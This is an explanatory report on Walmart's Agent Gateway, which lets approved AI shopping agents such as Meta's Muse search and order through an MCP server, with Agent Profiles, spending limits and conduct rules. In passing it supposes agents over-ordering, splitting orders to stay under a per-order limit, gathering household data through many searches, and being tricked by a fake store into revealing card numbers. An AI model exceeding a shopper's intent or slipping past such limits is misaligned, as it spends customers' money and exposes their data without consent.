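# The Walmart Agent Gateway and the dispute over AI agents that shop for customers

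## What Walmart announced in October 2026

The Walmart Agent Gateway is a server that lets AI agents approved by Walmart search the retailer's goods and place orders for its customers. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps. If someone asks for a week of school lunches, an agent can look up products, compare prices, fill a cart and pay, whereas a chatbot would only reply with suggestions. When Walmart announced the Gateway on October 21, 2026, American retailers were already divided over such agents. In September, Amazon banned Muse, a consumer agent that Meta had released that month, while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it, as Goswami reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026).

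The three parts of Walmart's announcement, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), are the Gateway, Agent Profiles and a set of terms for AI agents. A profile is a separate entry in a customer's Walmart account for one AI agent, with its own permissions and order record. Under the terms, an agent "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends", in the wording Sunil relayed in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (2026), and Walmart will block agents that break the rules. The plans also cover Sam's Club, Walmart's chain of membership warehouses. Anyone with a Walmart account will be able to use the tools without paying for a Walmart+ membership, according to *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

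John Furner, Walmart's chief executive, explained that customers decide how they shop, and if they choose to shop through an assistant, Walmart wants to be available there, with the customer still in control. Walmart acknowledged in its post that agents won't suit everyone. David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, still called buying through agents "experimental", though he thought top managers' backing was turning it into something real.

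### What was working and what was promised

On the day Walmart announced the Gateway, ordinary shoppers could use very little of it. Press accounts differ on how far along it was. Reuters reported that Walmart had "launched" it. A day later James, in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (2026), wrote that Walmart was still "building out" the Gateway, and EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reported that it would start as a test version for companies and developers. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account. Rijo found a page on Walmart.com where agent developers can request access, and Walmart describes the program there as early and invitation-only.

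These accounts are consistent if "launched" means that Walmart had opened a test version to firms it chose. Shoppers could not sign up for the Gateway themselves. A shopper's agent could use it only if Walmart had invited the company behind that agent.

Agent Profiles did not exist yet. Walmart promised them "in the next month" but gave no exact date. Rijo took this to mean late November at the latest, before the holiday peak. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) also gave November as the launch month.

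It is unclear whether Walmart kept to that schedule. *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), published on November 16 by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), described Walmart as still preparing to launch the profiles. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the article is a reposted commentary that mostly retells the October news, and elsewhere it treats the profiles' functions as already available. Walmart also had a few days left in its one-month window. The article says the Gateway is open only to approved agents, which matches the October beta. It does not establish the status of either part in early December.

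Walmart said it creates a profile automatically the first time an agent shops through the Gateway. Even an on-time launch of the profiles would therefore have done little for a customer whose agent Walmart had not yet let into the Gateway.

The terms took the least work to build of anything Walmart announced, and the press treated them as already in effect. They cover what agents do on Walmart and Sam's Club generally, and the penalty for breaking them is being blocked from Walmart's site. This suggests that Walmart intends them to apply even to agents that shop through the ordinary website without using the Gateway.

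### Two ways for a program to shop

A browser agent shops by reading and clicking through the website made for people. It loads a page, and the AI model receives a picture of the screen or the page's code. The model picks one action, such as typing "2% milk" into the search box. The software performs that action, and the model receives the updated page. An order can take dozens of these rounds, and a pop-up or a moved button can disrupt any of them. Walmart wrote that agents shopping on its site this way can be slow and error-prone and sometimes get stuck. The complaint follows from how the method works, though Walmart also has a reason to criticize the method because it is offering a replacement.

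The great advantage of the browser method is that it doesn't need the store's cooperation, since a browser agent can technically open any page that a person can. This is a large part of why there is a dispute. A store that wants to keep agents out has to detect and block them, whereas if agents could shop only through interfaces built for them, the store could simply not build one.

Alternatively, the store can run a server made for programs. The agent sends a short structured request and gets back product numbers, prices and stock, without having to read a page or find a button. This shifts work to the store, which must build the server and keep its product data in a form that a program can use. According to PYMNTS, whose research arm surveyed merchants, only 15% of them have product data ready for agents to read.

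#### The Model Context Protocol

The Gateway is a server of this second kind. Agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 that lets AI programs use tools and data offered by other systems. Without a shared standard, every agent maker would have to write a separate connection for every store.

In MCP, the *server* is the program on the store's side. It offers a list of *tools*, which are actions it will perform on request. The *client* is the software inside the AI application that communicates with the server. A *tool call* is a single request from the client to use one of those tools.

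Take a customer who tells an assistant to buy a gallon of 2% milk. (The tool names and the price here are invented.)

1. The client connects to the store's server and requests the list of tools. The list that comes back contains `search_products`, `add_to_cart` and `place_order`, each with a description in plain words and the details it needs.
2. The AI model reads the list and produces a tool call: `search_products`, with the search text "2% milk, 1 gallon".
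3. The client sends the call. The server runs the search in the store's own database and returns a few results, one of which is item 4471, at $3.42, in stock.
4. The model chooses item 4471 and produces the next call, `add_to_cart`, and then `place_order`.

The model has no direct access to the store's systems. It produces requests, which the server either carries out or refuses. A browser agent signed in as the customer can press any button the customer can, including the one that changes the delivery address. On the MCP route, the store decides which tools exist, so an agent can't change an address if the store offers no tool for it. The protocol doesn't prevent an agent from picking the wrong milk, however, because a mistaken order is still a valid tool call.

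#### OAuth

An agent can make a tool call for milk prices without an account, but it needs one to place an order, so the store must know whose account it is using. The crude solution is for the customer to give the agent a password. According to Walmart, agents today sign in with the customer's own credentials, so all purchases appear in one order history that doesn't show who bought what. Anyone with the password can also do whatever the owner can, and the owner can revoke that access only by changing the password everywhere it is used.

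OAuth, a common sign-in standard, avoids this by giving a program a limited, revocable key to an account instead of the password. Suppose a recipe app adds ingredients to a customer's grocery cart. The app first sends the customer to the store's own sign-in page with a request for permission to view and change the cart. The customer signs in and agrees. The store then issues the app a token, a long string of characters that gives access only to the cart, and the app attaches it to every request it makes. The customer can later cancel that token in the store's settings without changing the password or affecting other apps.

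MCP's specification uses OAuth for servers that need to know whose account a request involves. The linking step that Walmart describes is similar. The customer starts in the agent's app, signs in to their Walmart account, and authorizes the profile there. Walmart can then tell the agent's orders from the customer's because they no longer arrive under the same login. The permissions and spending limits that Walmart plans to attach to each agent depend on this distinction.

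### Whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse were connected

Reuters described the Gateway as a platform that lets assistants "such as" OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse connect directly with Walmart's systems. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) also gave Muse as its example. These are examples of the kind of agent Walmart has in mind, and Reuters did not report that any of the three had joined the beta.

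The three did have an older, separate link with Walmart. In its post, Walmart lists "conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others" among the places where it already sells.

Walmart's link with ChatGPT dates from October 2025, when the retailer announced a partnership with OpenAI to let shoppers buy products inside the chat. Mohamood (2025), who runs a company that sells AI shopping software, took the deal as a sign that customers might stop visiting store websites entirely. A partnership for Gemini followed in January 2026. Digiday's *Walmart says 'open partnerships' are central to its AI strategy* describes how Gemini customers search for products, fill a basket and pay with Google Pay without leaving the conversation.

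Meta's Muse is the newest of these agents. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that within days of Amazon's block, Meta announced a group of retail partners that did not include Amazon. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by late October, according to the data firm Sensor Tower, although Meta offered it only in the United States and Canada.

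Walmart had arrangements with all three before the Gateway, but none is confirmed to be connected through it. The deals with OpenAI and Google were partnerships with individual companies. Any agent maker can apply to use the Gateway under a common set of rules, including makers too small for Walmart to negotiate with.

### The question that divides the companies

Walmart and Amazon both sell through AI, and each has its own shopping assistant, Sparky at Walmart and Alexa for Shopping at Amazon. They disagree about whether a store should allow outside agents, meaning agents run by another company, to shop there and, if so, on whose terms.

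Most retailers and brands seem to expect to admit some shopping agents and to choose which ones. In a recent Boston Consulting Group survey, reported by Huxiu, 42% said they plan to make their products visible to outside agents that meet their conditions, 32% plan to accept only agents they have picked, and 6% plan to block outside agents. These plans are easy to state now, since few agents are buying much yet.

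Walmart's answer is yes, for agents that it has approved, through an entrance that it runs and under rules that it writes.

Amazon does not let AI agents shop on its site without its permission, and it has enforced this against Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Google's and OpenAI's agents are next.

Home Depot will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they are acting for, its chief information officer, Angie Brown, has said.

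The companies that make agents don't share a single position. Perplexity took the boldest one in November 2025, when Amazon sued it. Perplexity argued that an agent works for the customer, so it may go wherever the customer may go, and that the store has no say in which software the customer uses.

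## Walmart's position: let approved agents in through a server built for them

Walmart's case for the Gateway rests on the forecast that AI agents will become mainstream. Furner presented the new tools as preparation for that world at the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco, according to Сизов (2026), in *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway*. If he is right, customers will send agents to Walmart whether or not it wants them. Walmart will then have to choose between receiving them on a website that programs handle badly and receiving them at a server that it built for them and can supervise.

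The forecast could be wrong, or too early. Soon after Meta released Muse, Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. But even a small share of Walmart's customers would place a great many orders through agents. Walmart would waste some engineering work if it built the server and few agents came, but if many came and it had no server, it would have to fight them or put up with them on its website. That difference seems a better reason to build early than the forecast itself.

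In May 2025, Walmart (2025) compared shopping with an agent to a sophisticated web search that could also pay. It argued that to get further, customers would have to teach their agents about budgets, brands, sizes and preferred stores, and the industry would have to connect shoppers' agents to stores' own agents. The Gateway is a simpler connection because an MCP server only has to offer tools, which ordinary software can run, whereas the 2025 plan had AI on both sides. Walmart could still have put an AI model behind the Gateway's search tool, and an outsider would have trouble telling.

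The rest of Walmart's case is about control. In a later account of its AI plans, Walmart said it wanted a system where "customers retain choice, retailers maintain control of their experiences". A server makes that easier. Because a browser agent shares the customer's login, Walmart can't easily block the agent without also blocking the customer. On the Gateway, Walmart can count Muse's requests, refuse one kind of request, or cut Muse off entirely, and the customer can still shop by hand.

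Walmart has this control only while agents use the server. An agent that the Gateway refused could go back to clicking through the website, which is presumably why Walmart also set conduct rules and threatened to block agents when it announced the server.

### Muse goes first

In late November 2026, Walmart switched on Muse as the first agent that can buy for customers through the Gateway, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*, which relayed a November 23 report by The Verge. This confirms that Muse connects through the Gateway and that Agent Profiles exist, since Muse has one. The October announcement had left both points open. The profiles arrived about a month after that announcement, just before Black Friday, and shoppers could use them for the sales, according to the headline of Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*.

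*ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Walmart plans to open the Gateway to more developers and AI platforms. No reports yet indicate that ChatGPT or Gemini has moved from its older link with Walmart to the Gateway.

### One order, from admission to delivery

A customer might ask Muse to order a loaf of sourdough and a gallon of milk. Walmart and the press have described only the outline of what happens next, so much of the detail has to come from how MCP and OAuth normally work.

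Before any customer can do this, Meta needs an invitation from Walmart. Coverage of the announcement mentions no criteria, fee or timetable. The steps between requesting an invitation and getting one may resemble those in Walmart's program for companies that make software for its marketplace sellers. According to Walmart's *Get started as an approved Solution Provider*, a company fills in a form, Walmart reviews it, and the company then consults Walmart's partnerships team and gets access to a sandbox, a test system where mistakes do no harm. The process can take three to five weeks. An agent that spends customers' money seems to need at least as much testing, but Walmart may run the Gateway quite differently.

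MCP doesn't require approval of this kind, so Walmart has to add the restriction itself, and OAuth offers an obvious place for it. When a store registers an agent maker, it can issue an identifier for the agent, and its sign-in page can then give tokens only to programs on its list. A program that Walmart hadn't admitted could format every request perfectly and still never get a token. (The word "gateway" often means something else in this field. In Redpanda's *MCP Gateway*, the documentation of a commercial product, a gateway puts many MCP servers behind one address, and an administrator approves the servers that agents may use. Walmart approves the agents.)

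Next, the customer links their Walmart account by signing in from the Muse app. If Walmart uses OAuth here, as it does in its program for seller software, Muse then holds a token for that customer.

According to Сизов, when the customer then asks for the bread and the milk, Muse sends the request to Walmart, which returns matching products. In MCP this would be a call to a search tool. The tool might accept only words, or also a maximum price, a brand, a sort order and a request for the next page of results. Walmart doesn't seem to have published the tool list, which would show which of these it accepts.

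The returned information matters as much, because an agent can compare products only on the details it has. If each result includes a price and a size, Muse can work out which milk costs least per ounce. Muse can't consider customer reviews if the results omit them, although a browser agent could have read them on the product page. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) reports that Walmart's system covers its marketplace as well as its websites, so some results may come from other sellers.

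Muse can also compare the options for the customer, presumably on Meta's side, where Walmart can't see it. MCP doesn't stop an agent from querying two stores at once, and Instacart, the grocery delivery company, has also partnered with Muse. So Muse could in principle compare Walmart's milk with another store's. The rules that the press has quoted from Walmart's terms don't forbid this, though the full terms might.

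Walmart then helps build the cart. Muse most likely adds one item per tool call to a cart stored on Walmart's computers, because the total depends on information Walmart has and Muse may not, such as local stock and the delivery fee.

At checkout, the order total should include any offers and fees, and by default the customer has to approve the purchase. Walmart doesn't let agents see card data, so presumably the last tool call identifies the cart and Walmart charges a card already on the account. Walmart records the order under Muse's profile and can then pick, pack and deliver the groceries like any other online order. Muse has nothing left to do unless the server also offers tools for tracking or changing orders.

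### Finding the usual bread without the purchase history

A good shopping assistant should know which sourdough the customer likes. Sending Muse the customer's past orders would be the simplest way to arrange that, but it would also give Meta years of purchase records, including medicine and baby products, that Muse doesn't need to choose bread.

Walmart says it does this another way. If a customer tends to buy sourdough or a particular brand of milk, Walmart will help the agent find those items "without sharing the customer's broader shopping history", in the company's words as Sunil relayed them. Walmart hasn't explained the mechanism in the published accounts, but the natural design is easy to describe:

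1. Muse calls the search tool with the words "sourdough bread" and its token for this customer.
2. Walmart's server uses the token to find the account and checks the account's past orders for sourdough.
3. The customer has bought one particular loaf eleven times and another loaf once. (These numbers are invented.) The server puts the first loaf at the top of the results.
4. Muse receives the name, price and item number of that loaf. The record of twelve purchases stays with Walmart.

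This is a real gain in privacy, but the word "broader" limits Walmart's promise. Muse still learns something from each answer, such as that this customer probably prefers this loaf. One such fact is harmless, but an agent that searched for diapers, wine, dog food, allergy pills and a hundred other things could build up a fair picture of the household without seeing an order history. The server would reveal more if it labeled items as usual purchases, because Muse could also learn from a missing label. If it only ranked them first, Muse would have to guess whether a product was at the top because this customer likes it or because it is popular with everyone.

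Walmart's agent terms offer some defense, because they allow an agent to access only the information it needs for a task. An agent asked to buy milk, for example, doesn't need to search for allergy pills. Walmart can also see the pattern of searches on its server and could slow down or stop an agent that looks for information its task doesn't require. Neither defense covers the orders that Muse places itself. Meta knows about those orders, so a customer who does all their grocery shopping through Muse will in time give Meta its own history of their purchases.

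Walmart also has a commercial reason to keep the purchase history to itself. A record of what a household buys would help a rival win its business, and an agent that held the record could use it at any store. In this case, Walmart's interest happens to match the customer's interest in privacy.

### The conduct rules and the threat of blocking

Walmart's rules for agents are new. SlashGear compared retailers' terms of use before the October announcement and found that Target's already covered purchases by AI agents, while Walmart's didn't mention them. Walmart's new terms forbid agents to go beyond what the shopper intends. They also prohibit agents from changing a customer's payment method and limit them to the information they need, according to Sunil, who drew on a report by The Verge.

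Some of these rules are easier to enforce than others. The payment rule needs little enforcement on the Gateway, because Walmart can leave out any tool for changing a payment method. The Gateway's design also partly enforces the information rule, because the server returns only what its tools provide. But the example of the hundred searches shows that an agent can still gather a lot through permitted requests.

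The rule about the shopper's intentions is much harder to check, because Walmart doesn't see what the customer asked for unless Muse passes on the conversation. If the customer asks for one gallon of milk and Muse orders four, Walmart would probably find out only when the customer refused to approve the order, returned the milk or complained. Walmart could look for agents with unusually many refusals and returns, but it would detect a pattern of mistakes only some time after the agent had made them.

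Browser agents can open the payment page and the order history just as the customer can, so for them all of these rules are closer to promises than to technical limits.

In either case, Walmart says it will block agents that break its terms, although EconoTimes says only that it *may* block them. If Walmart blocks every offender, one faulty update could shut an agent out. Discretion would let Walmart forgive large partners and punish small ones. The published accounts don't mention warnings, time to fix the problem, or an appeal.

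Walmart can also block an agent much more easily on the Gateway. If it stops accepting the agent's tokens, every request from that agent fails at once, whereas on the website Walmart must first detect the agent. The threat of being blocked is therefore greater for agent makers that have cooperated than for those that never applied.

### "We price products, not people"

Walmart promises that agents will see the same prices as people, with any offers and fees shown before the purchase. "We price products, not people," the company said, according to EconoTimes.

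This promise addresses the worry that a store could charge agents more. Customers set their agents' spending limits with Walmart, so a customer who lets an agent spend up to $200 without approval has told Walmart something about what they are willing to pay. An agent may also be less likely than a person to notice that yogurt has gone up by forty cents.

Walmart was already defending its pricing before it announced the Gateway. In early October, while Amazon was advertising its sale days, Walmart spent part of the week explaining why shoppers shouldn't worry about how it sets prices, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Defends Its Pricing as Amazon Kicks Off Holiday Sales* (2026). Walmart argues in *Pricing* that its digital shelf labels, small screens that replace paper price tags, change how it shows prices but not how it sets them.

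The slogan is broader than Walmart's more careful wording, so someone who relies on it may think the company has promised more than it has. Walmart says in *Everyday affordability* that it doesn't use a customer's personal data to set "a higher individualized Walmart-controlled price". The word "higher" allows personal discounts. If Walmart gave half its customers a dollar off, the other half would pay a dollar more than the first half, but no one would have received a higher individualized price. "Walmart-controlled" seems to leave out prices set by marketplace sellers, whose goods an agent may well choose. Neither gap shows that Walmart charges people unfairly.

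Walmart's prices can differ between its stores and its website, so it is also unclear which shoppers' prices the agents' prices should match. *Walmart Rollbacks & Fragmented Reference Prices*, from the newsletter divfn, compared prices in a Walmart store with those on the website. Baby puff snacks cost $2.08 in the store and $2.97 online, and both prices were labeled "Rollback", Walmart's name for a temporary price cut. An agent given the online price would pay the same as a person shopping online and 89 cents more than a person in the store. A television cost $268 in both places, but the store presented this as a cut from $328 and the website as the regular price. These are a few examples from one outside observer, and retailers often charge different prices online.

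Outsiders could test much of this now that Muse is live. A tester would look up each of a few hundred products through Muse and by hand on the website at the same time, using the same account and delivery address. Any difference in the final total, including fees, would count against the promise. To find out whether Walmart prices by customer, the tester would repeat this with several accounts that have different limits ($50 and $200) and shopping histories. The accounts would need the same delivery area and membership status, since fees may depend on both.

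Even if every price matched, the customer would be protected only if the agent also saw a fair selection of products. Suppose, using invented prices, that the server offers Muse a loaf at $4.48, the same price anyone else would pay, but leaves out a similar loaf that Walmart sells for $3.12. Walmart would have kept its promise, but a customer who bought the first loaf would have paid $1.36 more than necessary.

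### Who decides what agents see, and which agents get in

Slobodan Manic, a columnist at Search Engine Journal, objects in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (2026) that Walmart decides which products Muse gets to choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. On the Gateway, Muse works from a list that Walmart wrote, though a customer may think of Muse as working for them.

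One reply to Manic's objection is that Walmart has always ranked its products. A person who searches for "sourdough" on Walmart.com also sees results in an order that Walmart chose. But that person can sort by price, look at later pages, or read the reviews, and a browser agent can do the same. Whether an agent on the Gateway can do so depends on the tools. The objection is much weaker if the search tool lets Muse sort by price and ask for more results, but it is serious if the tool returns only five products. Publishing the tool list would settle the question, and Walmart seems to have little to lose by it. It would be harder for Walmart to publish its ranking method, because sellers would use it to push their products up the list.

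Sellers have reason to care about this too. The American Bazaar, which Sunil writes for, reported in September on accusations that Walmart's and Amazon's own shopping chatbots suppressed products made in the USA. Such accusations are hard to prove or disprove while only the store can see how the ranking works.

The main objection to the Gateway is that Walmart alone decides which agents get in. PYMNTS observed that the retailer controls both an agent's entry and what it can see once inside. Walmart also runs a shopping assistant, Sparky, so it is judging applications from Sparky's competitors. The first agent it admitted came from Meta, one of the largest technology companies and already a Walmart partner. One case proves little, and starting a test with a big partner is sensible. But a small company that asks for access and hears nothing back would have no way of knowing why.

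Walmart does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The closest it has come is to say that customers remain free to choose their agents, that it intends to admit more agents, and that its rules are meant to protect customers. Some form of approval is necessary, because no store can let every program on the internet place orders on its customers' cards. But the need for approval doesn't explain why the criteria should be private, since Walmart could publish them and still turn away every unsafe agent. Nor does it explain why a rejected company shouldn't get a reason and a chance to appeal.

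For now, an agent that Walmart hasn't approved may still be able to shop through the website, slowly and with mistakes, as long as it follows the agent terms. Walmart therefore has less control over which agents can shop than it appears to. It would have nearly complete control if it blocked unapproved browser agents, as Amazon already does.

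## How customers limit an agent at Walmart

A customer controls an agent at Walmart through its Agent Profile, which doesn't require a Walmart+ membership. Each agent has its own profile, so a customer who uses Muse and a second agent can give them different permissions. Walmart lists an agent's purchases separately from the orders the customer places by hand, so a customer who sees an unexpected charge can check whether the agent made it.

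Walmart can offer these controls only for agents that use the Gateway, because a browser agent signed in with the customer's password has no profile to attach a limit to.

EconoTimes reports that customers can revoke an agent's access or delete its profile. Revoking access presumably stops new orders and keeps the list of old ones, while deleting the profile may remove that list too. Neither step erases what Meta already knows about the customer's shopping. A customer who once gave the same agent their Walmart password would also have to change it.

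### Approving every order

By default, the agent can search, compare and fill a cart, but Walmart won't accept the order until the customer approves it. This is the stricter of the two modes, and it is less convenient. For example, Muse could put together a grocery order overnight, but the order would wait until the customer woke up and approved it.

Walmart doesn't seem to have explained where the customer gives this approval. If Muse shows the question in its own app and passes on the answer, Walmart has to trust Muse's report that the customer said yes. If Walmart asks in its own app or on its own website, Muse can't supply the answer. MCP allows both designs, because a server can ask the agent's software to put a question to the user or to open a page on the store's site. The second is safer, but it sends the customer out of the app they chose to shop in.

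Meta has its own approval step. When it launched Muse in the UK in November, it said that shoppers must approve every purchase individually, even if they have already linked the store and have payment details on file, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse can keep comparing gift ideas after a shopper closes the app, but it needs their approval to check out.

If Meta applies the same rule to American customers at Walmart, an order will have to pass both companies' checks. A customer could tell Walmart that Muse may spend up to $100 without asking, and Muse would still ask about a $9 order. Walmart's other mode would then make little practical difference for Muse, which was the first agent to go live on the Gateway. But KBY Technologies presents the spending limit as one of the controls that Muse users get, so Meta may have made an exception for Walmart, or its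 American rule may differ.

### Letting the agent buy alone

In the other mode, the customer sets a spending limit and the agent can buy within it without asking. Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples. Rijo points out that these are not fixed tiers, so customers may be able to choose other amounts.

A customer could also tell Muse in the chat not to spend more than $100, but this protection is much weaker because it works only if the AI model retains the instruction and follows it. Walmart can check its own limit in ordinary software when the order arrives, so that check doesn't depend on the model. The agent also shouldn't be able to raise Walmart's limit unless Walmart gives it a tool to do so.

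Walmart may ask the customer to confirm an order even when it is below the limit. Walker (2026), in *Walmart announces platform for AI agents to make purchases with customer authorization*, and EconoTimes both report this, but neither specifies the circumstances. Sensible triggers would include a fifth order within an hour or a product unlike anything the customer has bought before. The extra check makes the limit safer but less predictable. For example, a customer who relies on Muse to reorder baby formula may find hours later that the order is still unconfirmed.

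#### A $100 limit, order by order

Suppose a customer sets a limit of $100, and Muse has not spent anything yet. If Muse places an order for $62, it goes through unless Walmart decides to ask the customer to approve it anyway. An order for $118 is over the limit, so Muse can't place it alone. Walmart would most likely ask the customer to approve it, though it could refuse the order outright.

Now suppose Muse places two $62 orders on one day. Each is below the $100 limit, but together they come to $124. Whether the second order goes through depends on whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month. Rijo noticed that Walmart's announcement didn't specify this.

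The three readings allow very different amounts of spending. In the table, "asks" means the customer has to approve the order. The customer is assumed to refuse.

| The $100 limit applies to | First $62 order | Second $62 order, same day | $62 order the next day | Most the agent can spend alone in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each order | buys | buys | buys | no maximum |
| each day | buys | asks | buys | $3,000 |
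| each month | buys | asks | asks | $100 |

If the limit applies to each order, it doesn't cap the agent's total spending. Ten orders of $95 would each be within the limit but cost $950 in total. An agent could also get the $118 order through by splitting it into orders of $62 and $56. It might do this simply because the customer asked for groceries in the morning and a birthday present in the afternoon. Walmart's right to ask for extra confirmation would be the main safeguard, but customers can't tell when Walmart will use it.

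A daily limit would stop the second $62 order, but Walmart would have to define a day. If the limit reset at midnight, Muse could spend $62 at 11 p.m. and another $62 at 1 a.m. Walmart could prevent this by counting spending over the previous 24 hours.

A monthly limit is the tightest, and Walmart would have to decide whether orders that the customer approves by hand count toward it. Suppose the customer approves the $118 order on the second of the month. Muse can't buy anything alone until the next month if that order counts, but still has its full $100 if it doesn't. Walmart would also have to decide whether returning a $62 order gives the agent $62 more to spend.

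The press accounts don't settle whether the limit applies to each order or to an agent's total spending. EconoTimes writes that Walmart may ask for confirmation even when "an order is within the limit", which suggests a limit on each order. Sunil writes of shopping within a "specified budget", and PYMNTS of capping an agent's spending, which both sound more like a running total. But these are journalists' paraphrases, and none of the writers was trying to answer this question.

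The sums may be a slightly better clue. Walmart plainly has groceries in mind, since its examples are bread and milk, and a limit of $50 a month would be of little use for a household's groceries, so a monthly limit is the least likely of the three. There is little evidence for choosing between a limit per order and a limit per day. Customers who have linked Muse can presumably check the settings screen. For anyone who can't find the answer there, the safest assumption is that the limit applies to each order, because that reading lets the agent spend the most.

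Each spending limit applies to one profile, whatever period it covers, so a customer who gives two agents $100 each has allowed $200 in total. The coverage mentions no limit for the whole account. As Walmart has described it, the limit restricts only the amount spent, so an agent with a $100 limit could buy $90 of video games as readily as $90 of groceries.

#### Groceries that cost more than expected

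Some grocery orders don't have a final price when the customer places them. A store that sells chicken by weight can't charge the exact amount until someone has picked out a package. Products also run out. Venkatesan (2021), in *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions*, described how Walmart used AI to help customers and personal shoppers, the employees who collect online orders, choose replacements for out-of-stock items.

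In an example with invented prices, Muse places an order for $96, and the limit is still $100. The chicken weighs more than expected, which adds $2. The usual coffee has sold out, and the replacement costs $5 more. If the customer pays the replacement's own price, the order comes to $103.

Walmart could handle this in at least three ways:

- It could compare only the original $96 with the limit. The order goes through, and the customer pays $103 for an order that they never approved.
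- It could check again after an employee has packed the groceries. The customer then has to approve the extra $3 while the frozen food waits, or Walmart has to take something out.
- It could leave a margin from the start. If Walmart treated every order with weighed goods as 10% more expensive, this one would count as $105.60, and Walmart would ask the customer before anyone packed anything.

The first option is the simplest and probably does little harm when the difference is $3. It also matches what happens to people who buy groceries online themselves, whose totals can change after they pay. But the difference would matter to a customer who chose a $100 limit because they had only $100 in the bank. The third option seems best for that customer, though it would lead to some unnecessary questions.

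Muse ordered one coffee and Walmart substituted another after Muse had finished, so the extra $7 isn't really Muse's doing. The same thing can happen when the customer approves every order, since they would have approved $96 and paid $103. An instruction to refuse substitutes would prevent most of these increases, if the Gateway lets an agent pass that instruction on.

Delivery fees are easier to handle because Walmart shows them before the purchase and can compare the full total with the limit. If the groceries cost $97 and delivery costs $8, the total is $105, which is over a $100 limit. If the limit includes fees, a customer who pays no delivery fee could buy slightly more groceries with the same $100.

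### How the card number stays hidden

When an agent buys something at Walmart, Walmart charges the card saved in the customer's account. The agent cannot see the card number or other card details, and it cannot change the payment method. If the card has expired, the agent has to tell the customer, who then enters a new one with Walmart.

The simplest alternative would be to give the agent the card number to type in at checkout. This works almost everywhere and requires nothing from the stores. It is also the riskiest arrangement, because the agent's maker may store the number, and a fake store could trick the agent into handing it over. A thief could then use the number at any store that accepts the card until the customer noticed and the bank canceled the card.

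A single-use payment token avoids most of this. The customer's bank or card company creates a stand-in number that works for one purchase, and it can limit that number to one store and a maximum amount. The agent gives the number to the store, which charges it. This token is different from the OAuth token that Muse uses repeatedly to identify itself to Walmart. The $103 grocery order would have failed if the bank had set the payment token's maximum at $96, so tokens for groceries need some room for a higher total.

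Under Walmart's arrangement, a thief who stole Muse's OAuth token for one customer would not get a card number to use elsewhere. The thief could at most shop at Walmart, within the permissions on Muse's profile, until the customer or Walmart cut off access. How much the thief could gain depends largely on whether the Gateway lets agents send orders to a new address.

The main drawback of Walmart's controls is that they protect the customer only at Walmart. Someone whose agent shops at five stores would need five such arrangements, and a $100 limit at each would allow $500 in total. A payment company can solve this by putting the limit on the card. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October FIS Global, a large payments processor, endorsed virtual cards made for agents, with built-in spending limits and lists of the stores where they work.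 One such card could limit an agent to $100 across all five stores.

A card company usually sees only the store and the total, whereas Walmart sees every item in the cart. Walmart could therefore offer finer limits than a bank can, such as letting an agent buy groceries but not electronics. It hasn't announced any such limits. A customer could in principle use both kinds of limit by saving a restricted virtual card in their Walmart account, if Walmart accepted it.

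Some banks are much less willing than Walmart to give agents access. Cross says that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab block unauthorized outside agents from moving customers' funds. The risk is greater at a bank because a customer can return a television but may never recover money sent to a stranger.

### Is an agent like an authorized user on a credit card?

Walmart says giving an agent a profile is like "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card". Banks call such a person an authorized user, meaning someone who can spend on another person's account without owning it.

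The controls on an agent do look like those on an added cardholder. CIBC, a Canadian bank, lets the main cardholder set spending limits for added cardholders and monitor their activity, according to its *Get the benefits of additional cardholders*. At Kohl's, the department store chain, an authorized user can buy things but can't change the account, much as an agent at Walmart can't change the payment method. In both cases the main customer can remove that access without closing the account.

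Capital One's *Understanding personal credit card user roles* distinguishes an authorized user, who has limited access, from an account manager, who has wide access and should be a partner or another trusted person. An agent that signs in with the customer's password, the practice Walmart is trying to replace, has at least as much access as an account manager. A profile gives the agent access closer to that of an authorized user.

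In some respects, Walmart restricts an agent more than a card issuer restricts an authorized user. According to *Adding an Authorized User to Your Credit Card*, by the American credit union Navy Federal, each authorized user gets a card with its own number. They can normally use it in any shop that takes the card, without asking the main cardholder first. An agent at Walmart gets no card, can't use its profile at another store, and has to ask before every purchase unless the customer changes the setting.

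The comparison is weakest on who the user is. Navy Federal suggests adding a spouse, a child or another family member, and asks for the person's date of birth and Social Security number. The main cardholder usually knows this person well and can ask them why they spent $80 on shoes. Muse is software that Meta runs for millions of people. Meta can replace the AI model behind it overnight, and the customer's permission will carry over to the new model unless someone withdraws it.

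Meta also has business interests, including partnerships with other retailers, while a spouse mostly shares the household's interest in not wasting money. Unpaid bills could also hurt an authorized user's own credit, because Kohl's reports the account's credit history to that user's credit bureau. Nothing similar can happen to Muse, although Meta would lose business if Walmart blocked it.

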